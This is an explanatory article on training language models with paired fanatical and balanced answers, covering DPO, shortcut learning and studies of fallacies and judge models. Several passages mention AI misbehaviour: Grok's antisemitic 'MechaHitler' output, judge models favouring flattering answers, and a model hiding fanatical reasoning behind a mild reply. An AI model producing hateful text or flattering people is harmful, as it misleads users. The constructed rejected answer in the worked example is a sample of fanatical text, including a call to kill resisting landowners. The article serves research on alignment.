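# Training language models to prefer balanced over fanatical reasoning with paired examples

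## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first on general text and then on examples of good and bad answers. This later training strongly influences how readily a model refuses requests, how sure it sounds, and how it responds to people who disagree. One proposal for this stage is to use pairs of answers to the same question, one reasoned as an ideological fanatic would reason and the other in a balanced way, and train the model to favour the balanced one.

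The proposal comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus and four co-authors posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 February 2026 and cross-posted to LessWrong. The essay's narration on the *EA Forum Podcast (Curated & popular)* lists them by their forum names as David_Althaus, Jamie_Harris, vanessa16, Clare_Diane and Will Aldred. In a forum comment, Althaus refers to a co-author called Clare Harris, presumably Clare_Diane.

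The proposal takes up one sentence of a narration that lasts two hours and 43 minutes. Althaus and colleagues write that two techniques "could leverage paired examples of fanatical versus balanced reasoning" to teach models to recognise and prefer the balanced kind. One technique is adversarial fine-tuning, which looks for examples that the current model handles badly. The other is preference optimisation, for which they cite the 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training on pairs of better and worse answers. They do not say how to write the pairs, how many a developer would need or how to check the result. They offer the idea as an alternative to methods they discuss first, and they seem keener on one of those, training a model to follow a written "constitution" of principles, as the AI company Anthropic does with Claude.

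The essay reports no experiment, and no known study has trained a model on pairs of fanatical and balanced reasoning and measured what changed. Researchers have tested parts of the proposal on other material by using preference training to shift models' political stances, rewarding even-handed answers, fine-tuning models on ideological text, and training them to refuse harmful requests. Those results are the best available guide to what the proposal would do, but applying them to fanaticism is an inference.

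### What the authors mean by fanaticism

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three characteristics, which they call the "fanatical triad". They chose these three because they found them in nearly all the relevant historical cases and because a short list is easy to remember.

Dogmatic certainty is the conviction that one has found an infallible authority, such as a holy book, a party or a leader. Fanatics consider doubt about that authority evil as well as mistaken. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, expressed this certainty when he declared that "the Führer is always right".

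In Manichean tribalism, the fanatic divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The name comes from Manichaeism, an ancient religion whose followers saw the world as a struggle between light and darkness. The hated group can grow to include people who reject only part of the creed. Stalin, for example, executed Trotskyists, who were also communists.

Unconstrained violence is the willingness to use any means. To people who believe victory will redeem the world, ordinary moral limits look like weakness. Islamic State (ISIS) fighters, for example, filmed themselves burning victims alive and proudly distributed the footage.

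The authors fear this pattern partly because of what fanatics might do with advanced AI, such as permanently locking in their values, and partly because of its historical record. They count 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. These events killed 266 million people in total, 181 million of them in the ten worst, and the authors judge fanaticism a major driver of eight of those ten. The count covers intentional mass killing, not accidental famines or pandemics, and the authors say that many of their classifications are uncertain. Althaus has also responded to the objection that the argument is circular because anyone who counts only intentional killings will naturally find fanatics behind them. He replied that people also kill intentionally for strategy, resources or personal glory, and that fanaticism was not the main driver of two of the ten worst events, the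 First World War and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, which the authors attribute mainly to greed. This answers the charge of circularity but doesn't show how much of the killing would have happened anyway, for reasons of power or grievance, with some other justification. Althaus treats the count as one argument among several, and writes that he would worry about fanaticism as a long-term risk even if it had caused only a few atrocities.

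A person can have one of the three marks without the others, so the authors treat them as separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. They give the example of a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi". A Bayesian holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, so this Nazi would lack absolute certainty and could still change his mind. Someone without hatred of an out-group would have no motive for mass harm, and someone unwilling to use violence would not act even on hateful beliefs. On this account, the most dangerous fanaticism needs a high level of all three. Training pairs that contrasted only a confident tone with a hesitant one would therefore address certainty but might leave hatred and violence untouched.

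Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time, but who remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and explicitly opposed violence. The distinction is less clear than this example suggests, since psychological research they also cite links stronger moral conviction with less tolerance and less cooperation. It still matters for the proposal, because a model that learned to treat every firm moral claim as a warning sign would wrongly score King's speeches as fanatical.

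Fanatical reasoning can also be calm. One reader of the essay objected that confident, seemingly rational worldviews can be as dangerous as open zealotry, and cited American support for the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66. Althaus agreed that the United States was substantially responsible for such atrocities, but attributed them to a fanatical anti-communism that dehumanised its enemies and held that defeating them justified any means. If he is right, even policy memos and intelligence reports can have all three marks, and people labelling training examples need to judge them by more than their tone.

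The proposal does not define "balanced". Reversing the triad gives a workable definition, in which balanced reasoning weighs evidence and opposing views fairly, stays open to correction and respects moral limits. It may still reach a firm conclusion. Decision theorists also use "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny chance of vast value to a modest certain gain, but that sense is unrelated to the proposal.

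### Why shape the character of an AI

Most of the essay concerns fanatical people. The proposal appears in a shorter part about AI systems, where Althaus and colleagues ask what character developers should give them. They describe a spectrum that starts with a system that carries out every human command. Further along, a system advises the people it serves and tries to guide them. At the far end, a system has its own values and acts on them.

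Their case for the adviser starts from the fact that people already bring political and moral questions to chatbots. A truth-seeking adviser might steer even a fanatical user in a more sensible direction, while a sycophantic one would reinforce whatever the user already believed. A developer could also build one to encourage harmful views. Their case for autonomous systems is far more speculative. They suggest that the character of superintelligent AI could be among the most important influences on the long-term future, even if humans had lost control of the AI. They expect a universe of "super-Buddhas" to have much more flourishing and much less suffering than one of "super-Stalins".

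Althaus and colleagues anticipate the objection that current models show no sign of fanaticism. They grant that Claude seems consistently thoughtful and balanced, but point to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 produced extreme antisemitic and racist statements and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode shows that a widely used model can produce such text. It is weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because a chatbot's output depends on its training, the standing instructions its operator gives it and the material it is reading. They do not say which of these caused Grok's statements, and training on paired examples changes only the model itself.

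A balanced model would also do little about a danger the authors rate very highly, a fanatic in charge of a powerful and obedient AI. They note that an AI aligned with Stalin probably would not bring about utopia. Whoever controls the training chooses which answer in each pair counts as better, so a fanatical developer could swap the labels and produce a fanatical model with the same method. The proposal therefore assumes that the developer wants balance.

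### Why not remove fanatical texts

Althaus and colleagues argue against the simpler remedy of keeping fanatical writing, such as Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, out of the training data. They say such filtering does not seem to work well even for fairly narrow areas of knowledge. They also say it would invite abuse, since developers could censor whatever they disagreed with, and would weaken a model's grasp of how fanatical movements arise, function and spread. To support the last point, they cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among strong believers. They credit the effect partly to GPT-4's detailed knowledge of the theories, which let it offer convincing counter-arguments.

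The claim about how well filtering works is the most vulnerable of the three, because better filters could overturn it. The argument from knowledge would hold even if filters were perfect, and it fits the proposal best. To reject fanatical reasoning, a model has to be able to distinguish it from balanced reasoning, and the worse answer in each pair is itself fanatical text. The authors would rather have models know the horrors of history and hold values that explain why a book like *Mein Kampf* is so misguided. They also suggest adding synthetic text that displays impartiality, compassion and humility to the first phase of training.

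One of the authors' own observations is evidence against leaving the work to later training. They report that in the first days after Grok 3's release, xAI's engineers had trouble stopping the model from naming Musk when users asked who spreads the most disinformation. They presume that the training text had discussed Musk in negative terms, and they conclude that changing a model's "values" after its first phase of training is far from trivial. Training on pairs happens after that phase, so perhaps the largest open question about the proposal is whether it can change a model's values deeply enough.

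### How a language model learns from examples

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. After "People who disagree with us are", for example, a model might give "mistaken" a probability of 10% and "evil" 1%. To write an answer, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

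The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the light of everything before it. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

If the three words of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer's probability is their product, 0.01. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make some texts more probable and others less.

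Pre-training is the long first phase. The model processes trillions of words from books, websites and other sources, and each adjustment makes the word that came next a little more probable. Those sources include both fanatical tracts and refutations of them, so the model learns to continue either kind of text, and which kind it produces depends heavily on the prompt.

All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. SFT on balanced answers alone would train the model to imitate them. Other answers would become less probable, since probabilities must sum to one, but nothing in the examples would identify fanatical reasoning in particular as something to avoid.

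Comparisons supply that missing information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model to score answers as the raters would. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Althaus and colleagues suggest that developers could also use this stage to reward epistemic humility and penalise fanatical patterns of reasoning, and could screen the raters themselves for undesirable traits. They note as a weakness that raters tend to reward answers that tell them what they want to hear. A rater with fanatical sympathies would therefore pass those sympathies on to the model.

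A preference pair records one such comparison. It contains a prompt, a chosen answer marked as better, and a rejected answer marked as worse. In the proposal, the chosen answer would reason in a balanced way and the rejected one fanatically. DPO trains directly on these pairs, without a reward model.

The goal is for models both to recognise balanced reasoning and to prefer it, which are separate abilities. A model recognises fanaticism if it can label a passage correctly when asked, and it prefers balance if it is more likely to write balanced reasoning than fanatical reasoning. A model could label every fanatical passage correctly and still write one under the right prompt. Pre-training may already have supplied much of the ability to recognise fanaticism, while preference training acts on what the model writes.

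Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace may run to thousands of words, and users often see only a summary of it or nothing at all. It consists of predicted words like any other text, so developers can train on it in the same way. Althaus and colleagues speak of examples of "reasoning" without saying whether they mean the trace or the argument in the final answer. The distinction matters because a model might work through a question in fanatical terms and then give a mild reply, and a pair made up only of final answers would not show this.

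## Constructing a pair of balanced and fanatical answers

A preference pair marks one answer as better without giving the reason. During training, a model learns whatever differences recur across thousands of pairs, whether or not the writers intended them. Anyone applying the proposal would therefore need pairs whose answers differ in the three fanatical traits and as little as possible otherwise.

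### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks whether the government should break up large estates and give the land to the families who farm it. Reasonable people disagree about land reform, and fanatics have taken both sides. The pair below is the author's own illustration, not taken from a dataset. Both answers support the reform, and each is four sentences and 95 words long.

| Balanced answer (chosen) | Fanatical answer (rejected) | Fanatical trait |
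|---|---|---|
| Yes, the government should break up the largest estates and give the land to the families who farm it. | Yes, the government should break up the largest estates and give the land to the families who farm it. | None |
| Farmers who own their fields have more reason to improve them, but harvests could fall if the new owners cannot get credit, and poor results in the first districts would be a reason to stop. | The founders of our movement settled for all time who should own the land, and no harvest, however bad, could ever show that they were wrong, because the truth does not depend on results. | Dogmatic certainty |
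| Many landowners inherited their estates and broke no law, and their fear of losing a livelihood deserves a serious answer. | Landowners are parasites by birth, and their talk of losing a livelihood is one more lie told to honest people. | Hatred of an out-group |
| The state should pay them a fair price and let them appeal to a court, even if that slows the reform. | The state should take all they have and kill any of them who resist, because no court may stand above the reform. | Readiness to use any means |

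The balanced answer makes the same recommendation just as plainly. It also names a result that would count against the reform, takes the landowners' fears seriously, and accepts legal limits that slow the reform.

Even this pair has accidental differences. Only the fanatical answer insults anyone, and only the balanced one contains the word "if". After training on many similar pairs, a model might avoid insults and add conditions while still treating a leader's word as beyond question.

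### What else a model could learn

A careless writer would leave much larger differences, and a model could learn any of them instead of the intended one.

| Difference | A careless pair | What the model might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three balanced paragraphs against two fanatical lines | Write more |
| Politeness | A courteous answer against an insulting one | Be courteous, whatever the content |
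| Hedging | "Perhaps" throughout one answer and nowhere in the other | Sound unsure |
| Refusal | One answer declines the question and the other engages | Decline political questions |
| Vocabulary | Only the fanatical answer contains "enemy" or "traitor" | Avoid those words, even when explaining history |
| Conclusion | The balanced answer opposes land reform and the fanatical one supports it | Oppose land reform |

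Training can greatly exaggerate a small difference between chosen and rejected answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. They trained it with DPO on pairs whose chosen answer had three headings and whose rejected answer had two. The model then averaged 81.1 headings, turning nearly every word into one. When both answers in a pair had three headings, the average rose only to 6.1. If balanced answers had slightly more hedges than fanatical ones, the same kind of training might make a model hedge so much that it gives no useful answer.

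Length has caused this problem in practice. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes pairs in which the more accurate answer tended to be shorter because it left out false statements. The model learned this difference in length during DPO, and its answers became much shorter. The researchers responded by pairing answers of similar length.

A simple calculation shows how much a surface feature gives away. Suppose a hedging phrase appears in a share *p*₁ of the chosen answers and a share *p*₂ of the rejected ones, and that the two answers in a pair were written independently. Someone who checks only for the phrase, and guesses when both answers or neither contain it, will pick out the chosen answer with this accuracy, as Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove:

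accuracy = ½ + ½ × |*p*₁ − *p*₂|

If 80% of balanced answers and 10% of fanatical ones contain the phrase, guessing from the phrase alone is 85% accurate. The target is 50%, the same as chance. Developers can check many features at once by training a simple classifier that sees only style. They also need to check each topic separately, because a model could learn a different shortcut for each topic even if the overall averages match. For example, balanced answers might be longer than fanatical ones on religion and shorter on land reform.

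Writing more pairs of the same kind would not remove a shortcut. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that a misleading feature can enter in two ways. Chosen answers may have more of it, or it may vary with the real difference, as it would if the most hateful answers were also the shortest. Both come from how people or models produce the data, so a larger sample has them too.

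To remedy this, Moya and colleagues add "ties", pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style, with each answer marked as better half the time. For land reform, a tie might pair a blunt answer with a courteous one, both balanced. Ties have no effect if the model already has no preference between the two styles, so Moya and colleagues select ties where it strongly prefers one. This gives about the same benefit as selecting ties at random, but needs fewer examples.

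Planning to match paired answers in length and style doesn't guarantee that they will match. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of models trained on harmful advice, specified the length and hedging of harmful answers in its generation instructions. Its two harmful datasets were well matched, but its harmless control set was not. The control set's chosen answers averaged 138.5 tokens, against 107.2 for the rejected ones, and contained more hedges. An exclamation mark appeared in 41% of the chosen answers and in none of the rejected ones.

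### Controls for conclusions, tone and ideology

Both answers in the worked pair reach the same conclusion, but a dataset of such pairs would still teach the model to support land reform if every answer supported it. Each question therefore needs at least two pairs, one in which both answers favour the reform and one in which both oppose it. This also keeps the value gap, the difference between the stances of the chosen and rejected answers, small. The method is limited because the reasoning and the conclusion cannot be separated on some questions. For example, no balanced answer concludes that the state should exterminate a minority.

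Some chosen answers should be firm. A balanced answer can say flatly that a state must not torture prisoners, reply to the best argument for torture and avoid demonising the people who make it. Without such examples, a model might learn that balance means having no opinion.

Some rejected answers should be calm and polite, so that politeness doesn't reliably indicate which answer is better. A fanatical answer on land reform might thank the user for a thoughtful question, express regret, and calmly explain that landowning families must disappear because the party's doctrine allows no exceptions.

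Each of the three traits also needs its own examples. If every rejected answer had all three, a model might learn to avoid only the most conspicuous one, probably the call for violence, which ordinary safety training already covers. The "Bayesian Nazi" in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is open to evidence but full of hatred, and a rejected answer could reason the same way.

Each ideology should appear in both the chosen and the rejected answers. The rejected answers could include some from fascist, communist, anti-communist, religious and nationalist fanatics, and from fanatics for causes the developers like. The chosen answers should include some from a communist and a religious conservative who reason well. Otherwise the model could learn to treat a mention of God or class struggle as a sign of the worse answer.

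### Editing one answer into the other

One way to keep two answers similar is to write one and edit it to produce the other. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), described in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The model being trained writes an answer, which becomes the rejected one. A stronger model then improves it while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen one.

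The CLAIR experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 32,000 prompts, with GPT-4-turbo as the reviser. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared about 43% of their tokens, compared with 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer instead of a revision. The best model trained on CLAIR pairs gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers.

That headline figure is the best of 18 versions saved during training, and the average gain was 2.93 points. It also depended on APO-zero, a training objective that the same researchers designed to raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. With ordinary DPO, the best CLAIR model gained only 0.55 points on that test. Training on pairs made by having GPT-4-turbo pick the better of two answers from the same model gave a gain of 4.00. On a later edition of the test, the two kinds of pair were almost level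 under DPO, at 5.05 and 5.20.

CLAIR clearly beat the fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo. Under DPO, even the best model trained on the fresh answers lost 5.00 points on the first edition and 3.10 on the later one. The same strong model wrote the chosen answers in both datasets, so the fresh answers probably did worse because they differed from the rejected ones in too many irrelevant ways. For DPO, this evidence supports controlling the differences within a pair, but it doesn't show that editing is better than selecting from a model's own answers.

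Applying CLAIR to fanaticism would probably mean reversing the direction of the edit. A current chatbot rarely answers a question about land reform like a fanatic, so its draft would usually be the balanced answer, and the reviser would have to add the fanatical traits. A developer could instead prompt the model to play a fanatic and then revise its answer to be balanced. That would be closer to how CLAIR was tested, but a light edit might leave some of the fanatic's framing in the chosen answer.

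### How good the balanced answer has to be

Writing thousands of excellent answers about contested questions would take a lot of work, and it may be unnecessary. According to Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis, the gap in quality between the two answers can matter more than how good either one is. A model can improve by training to prefer a mediocre answer to a poor one, even if it could already write something better than both.

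One test paired answers from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with even worse answers. SFT on the better answers lowered Llama's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, because it learned to imitate weaker work. DPO on the pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

A larger test trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model, on chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. Its average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu dataset, which was built with much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, produced 63.0. Gains grew as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less, probably because that model was far weaker than the one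 being trained.

If this carries over to fanaticism, competent balanced answers would be enough, and making the fanatical ones more monstrous would add little. But Geng and colleagues measured knowledge, mathematics and other abilities rather than values. The recipe also failed when Curci and colleagues used several pairs of larger and smaller models to produce training data for a small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT. Its average score over four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points, whereas the original data, drawn from many models, raised it by 4.80. They attribute the failure to the styles of the two source models, which reveal the label in every pair, and found that using more source models partly helped.

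A fanaticism dataset could easily have the same weakness. Many chatbots refuse to write fanatical text, so a developer might use a mainstream model for the balanced answers and a less restricted one for the fanatical answers. The model in training could then learn to tell the two models' writing apart. Having several models write both kinds of answer would make that harder.

In *Decomposing the Delta* (April 2026), Lee, Zhou and colleagues studied what a model learns from pairs of reasoning traces about mathematics. They built four kinds of pair by combining correct and incorrect final answers, including pairs in which an incorrect solution was labelled as better than a correct one. Training on each kind raised the model's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual arrangement, with a correct solution preferred over an incorrect one, worked best.

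They then had a judge model rate each trace on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and whether each step followed from the last. The coherence of the steps most reliably predicted which pairs were worth using. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. A wider gap in ability between the models writing the two traces did little for results in mathematics but improved them in science and coding, which the training data did not cover.

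These results suggest that training could work with pairs that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. But they also show that a model can improve even when the labels favour wrong answers, so part of the gain must come from something other than correctness. An experiment on fanaticism should therefore include a run with the labels swapped. If the model became more balanced in that run too, the labels would not explain the improvement.

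### Training on sound and fallacious arguments

The closest precedent for the proposal contrasts sound arguments with fallacious ones. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) started with 1,968 short arguments for or against various positions and assumed that these arguments were sound. For each, they had ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts on the same topic, giving 7,872 pairs. The fallacies covered 13 types, such as faulty generalisation, false causality and personal attack, in proportions taken from a collection of real examples.

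They first used SFT to teach two models, Llama-2 and Mistral, to write arguments. They then compared five ways of training on the fallacy data:

- DPO trained directly on the pairs.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used a separate reward model, as in the RLHF process described earlier.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) labels individual answers as good or bad and does not need pairs.
- Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) resembles DPO but does not compare the model with a frozen copy of itself.
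- Fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO), their own method, added a second task to CPO. A small classifier attached to the model had to name the type of fallacy in each rejected argument, with larger penalties for errors on common types.

GPT-4 then checked the models' arguments on 400 test items for fallacies, along with Llama-2's arguments on 100 topics from another source. The table shows the percentage of arguments that GPT-4 labeled fallacious.

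| Training | Llama-2 | Mistral | Llama-2, other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.5 | 32.5 | 58 |
| DPO | 31 | 33.75 | 61 |
| PPO | 26 | 29 | 52 |
| CPO | 28 | 30 | 63 |
| KTO | 27.75 | 27.75 | 44 |
| FIPO | 17 | 19.5 | 45 |

Preference training reduced fallacies in most cases, but DPO, the method the proposal names, did worst on the main test and made Mistral slightly worse. Naming the type of error seems to have helped a good deal. When Mouchel and colleagues penalised errors on all fallacy types equally, Llama-2's fallacy rate with FIPO rose from 17% to 29%. The equivalent for fanaticism would be to label which of the three traits each rejected answer contains.

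Most of FIPO's improvement came from reducing Llama-2's faulty generalisations, which fell from 27.5% of arguments to 7%. Appeals to emotion and false dilemmas, which are closer to fanatical rhetoric, each rose from 1% to 2.5%. Those increases amount to only a few arguments out of 400, but they show that a large overall improvement can leave the most relevant faults in place.

A simple instruction also reduced fallacies surprisingly well. Before any training, Llama-2 wrote fallacious arguments on 55% of 100 topics. The rate fell to 21% when the prompt defined fallacies, gave two examples and included an instruction to avoid them. For Mistral, it fell from 38% to 18%. The topics differed from those in the main test, so the comparison with FIPO is rough, but any trial of the proposal should check whether training works better than simply asking the model to reason in a balanced way.

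The pairs had the kind of flaw Curci and colleagues describe. ChatGPT wrote all the rejected arguments, while the chosen ones came from an existing dataset, so a model could have learned to avoid ChatGPT's style. The arguments were only 5 to 20 words long. Soundness is also only part of balance, since a fanatic can reason from the premise that landowners are parasites without making a logical error.

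Later work has focused more on recognising fallacies. In Touché's research competition *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), systems detect and classify them, and *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tests how well models withstand them. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that detectors often react to words like "therefore" or to an authoritative tone. Singh added 703 closely matched pairs of valid and fallacious arguments to a detector's training data. On 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, the detector then wrongly flagged 26.7% of the valid ones, down from 64%.

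Even those pairs show how hard it is to change only one thing. One valid example concludes that a man who has not eaten for 12 hours is "probably hungry", while its fallacious counterpart concludes that he "must be a terrible guitar player". The examples differ in logic, as Singh intended, but also in confidence. In a dataset about fanaticism, that second difference would train a model to disfavor firm statements.

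### Who decides which answer is better

A writer who sets out to produce one balanced and one fanatical answer knows which label each should have, but the answers still need to be checked to make sure they came out as intended. Answers sampled from a model have no labels. People, a judge model, or a judge model with written principles could do the checking and labeling.

People disagree even about narrow questions of logic. Two raters who checked 100 of Singh's arguments agreed on 84% of them. Raters' politics can affect their judgments of fanaticism more than their judgments of logic, so the choice of raters matters. Mouchel and colleagues recruited only native English speakers living in the United States to check GPT-4's verdicts on fallacies. A similar group judging fanaticism might consider an idea extreme because it is rare in American politics.

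Judge models are cheaper, but their preferences differ from people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had models and people compare pairs of answers, one of which had been rewritten to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Three leading chatbots of the time chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The chatbots also favored vague answers more than people did. This is worrying for a method meant to reward balance, because a vague answer can easily be mistaken for a balanced one. Extra training on pairs that marked the rewritten version as worse reduced the overall rate of disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

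Written principles, like those in Anthropic's constitution, at least let outsiders see and dispute the standard. One principle might be that the judge should prefer the answer that describes what evidence would change its conclusion. *Truth or Sophistry?* takes a similar approach with human annotators, who check each argument against a written definition of the fallacy it should contain. Judges still have to interpret the principles, though, and the people who write them have political views too.

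Developers could check a label by swapping the groups in the answer and seeing whether the label changes. A rater who objects to "peasants are parasites" but accepts "landowners are parasites" is judging the target rather than the reasoning. Developers could also recruit raters from opposing political camps and discard or rewrite the pairs they disagree on.

Those checks would miss an assumption that all the raters shared. In the worked example, the balanced answer includes paying landowners a fair price. Some supporters of land reform would object that owners whose families seized the land deserve no payment, and they could argue this without dogma, hatred or violence. If every chosen answer included compensation, the model would learn a view about property along with the habit of balanced reasoning.

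## How direct preference optimisation learns from a pair

DPO adjusts a model so that the chosen answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same goal as RLHF, but DPO does not require the language model to write new answers during training. In the paper's tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked at least as well as RLHF with PPO. One step in the derivation reduces the computation DPO needs and also helps to explain how it can go wrong.

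### From a choice to a loss

The derivation starts with a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*). If *y*⁺ is the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one, the probability that a rater picks *y*⁺ is:

P(*y*⁺ over *y*⁻ | *x*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*⁻))] = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

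Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1.7 gives about 85%.

RLHF looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) for the reference model's probability. For each prompt, RLHF maximises the average of this quantity over the answers that π writes:

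*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

The term after the minus sign penalises moving away from the reference model, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

This problem has an exact solution, π*:

π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

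The best model, π*, gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the average above equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the highest average.

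Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the solution can be rearranged to give the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π*(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and the term cancels. DPO then puts the model in training in place of π* and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the rater picks the chosen answer:

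loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

The two terms inside σ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻. Their difference is the margin. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which widens the margins.

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. Both pushes have the same weight, β × σ(*r*⁻ − *r*⁺). The σ factor is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

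### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the prompt is a request to speak as a revolutionary. The reference model gives the balanced answer a log-probability of −120 and the fanatical one −110, so the fanatical answer is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Balanced answer | Fanatical answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −110 | 0 | 0.693 |
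| Balanced answer rises | −118 | −125 | 1.7 | 0.168 |
| Both answers fall | −124 | −131 | 1.7 | 0.168 |

If training raises the balanced answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the fanatical answer's by 15, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 15) = 1.7. If training lowers them by 4 and 21, the margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 21), again 1.7. The loss is the same in both cases, although in the second the balanced answer is e⁴, or about 55, times less likely than under the reference model.

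The loss can fall while the fanatical answer remains more likely than the balanced one. Log-probabilities of −119 for the balanced answer and −113 for the fanatical one would cut the loss to 0.513, but the fanatical answer would still be about 400 times more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the rejected answers in their revised pairs were still more likely than the chosen ones after training.

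### When both answers become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this problem likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers.

Part of the reason is that *Z*(*x*) cancels, which leaves nothing in the loss to keep the combined probability of the two answers steady. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with three possible answers, at 40%, 30% and 30%. Training on a pair made of two of them can lower both and raise the third, which no rater judged. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO's loss is the same whether the penalty for leaving the reference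 model covers all possible answers or only those in the dataset. In the second case, the best solution gives each answer in the dataset at most 1/e, about 37%, of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen without the long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity that earlier researchers had blamed for it. They gave three small models a statement and had them agree or disagree in one token, then trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No"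 and "Never".

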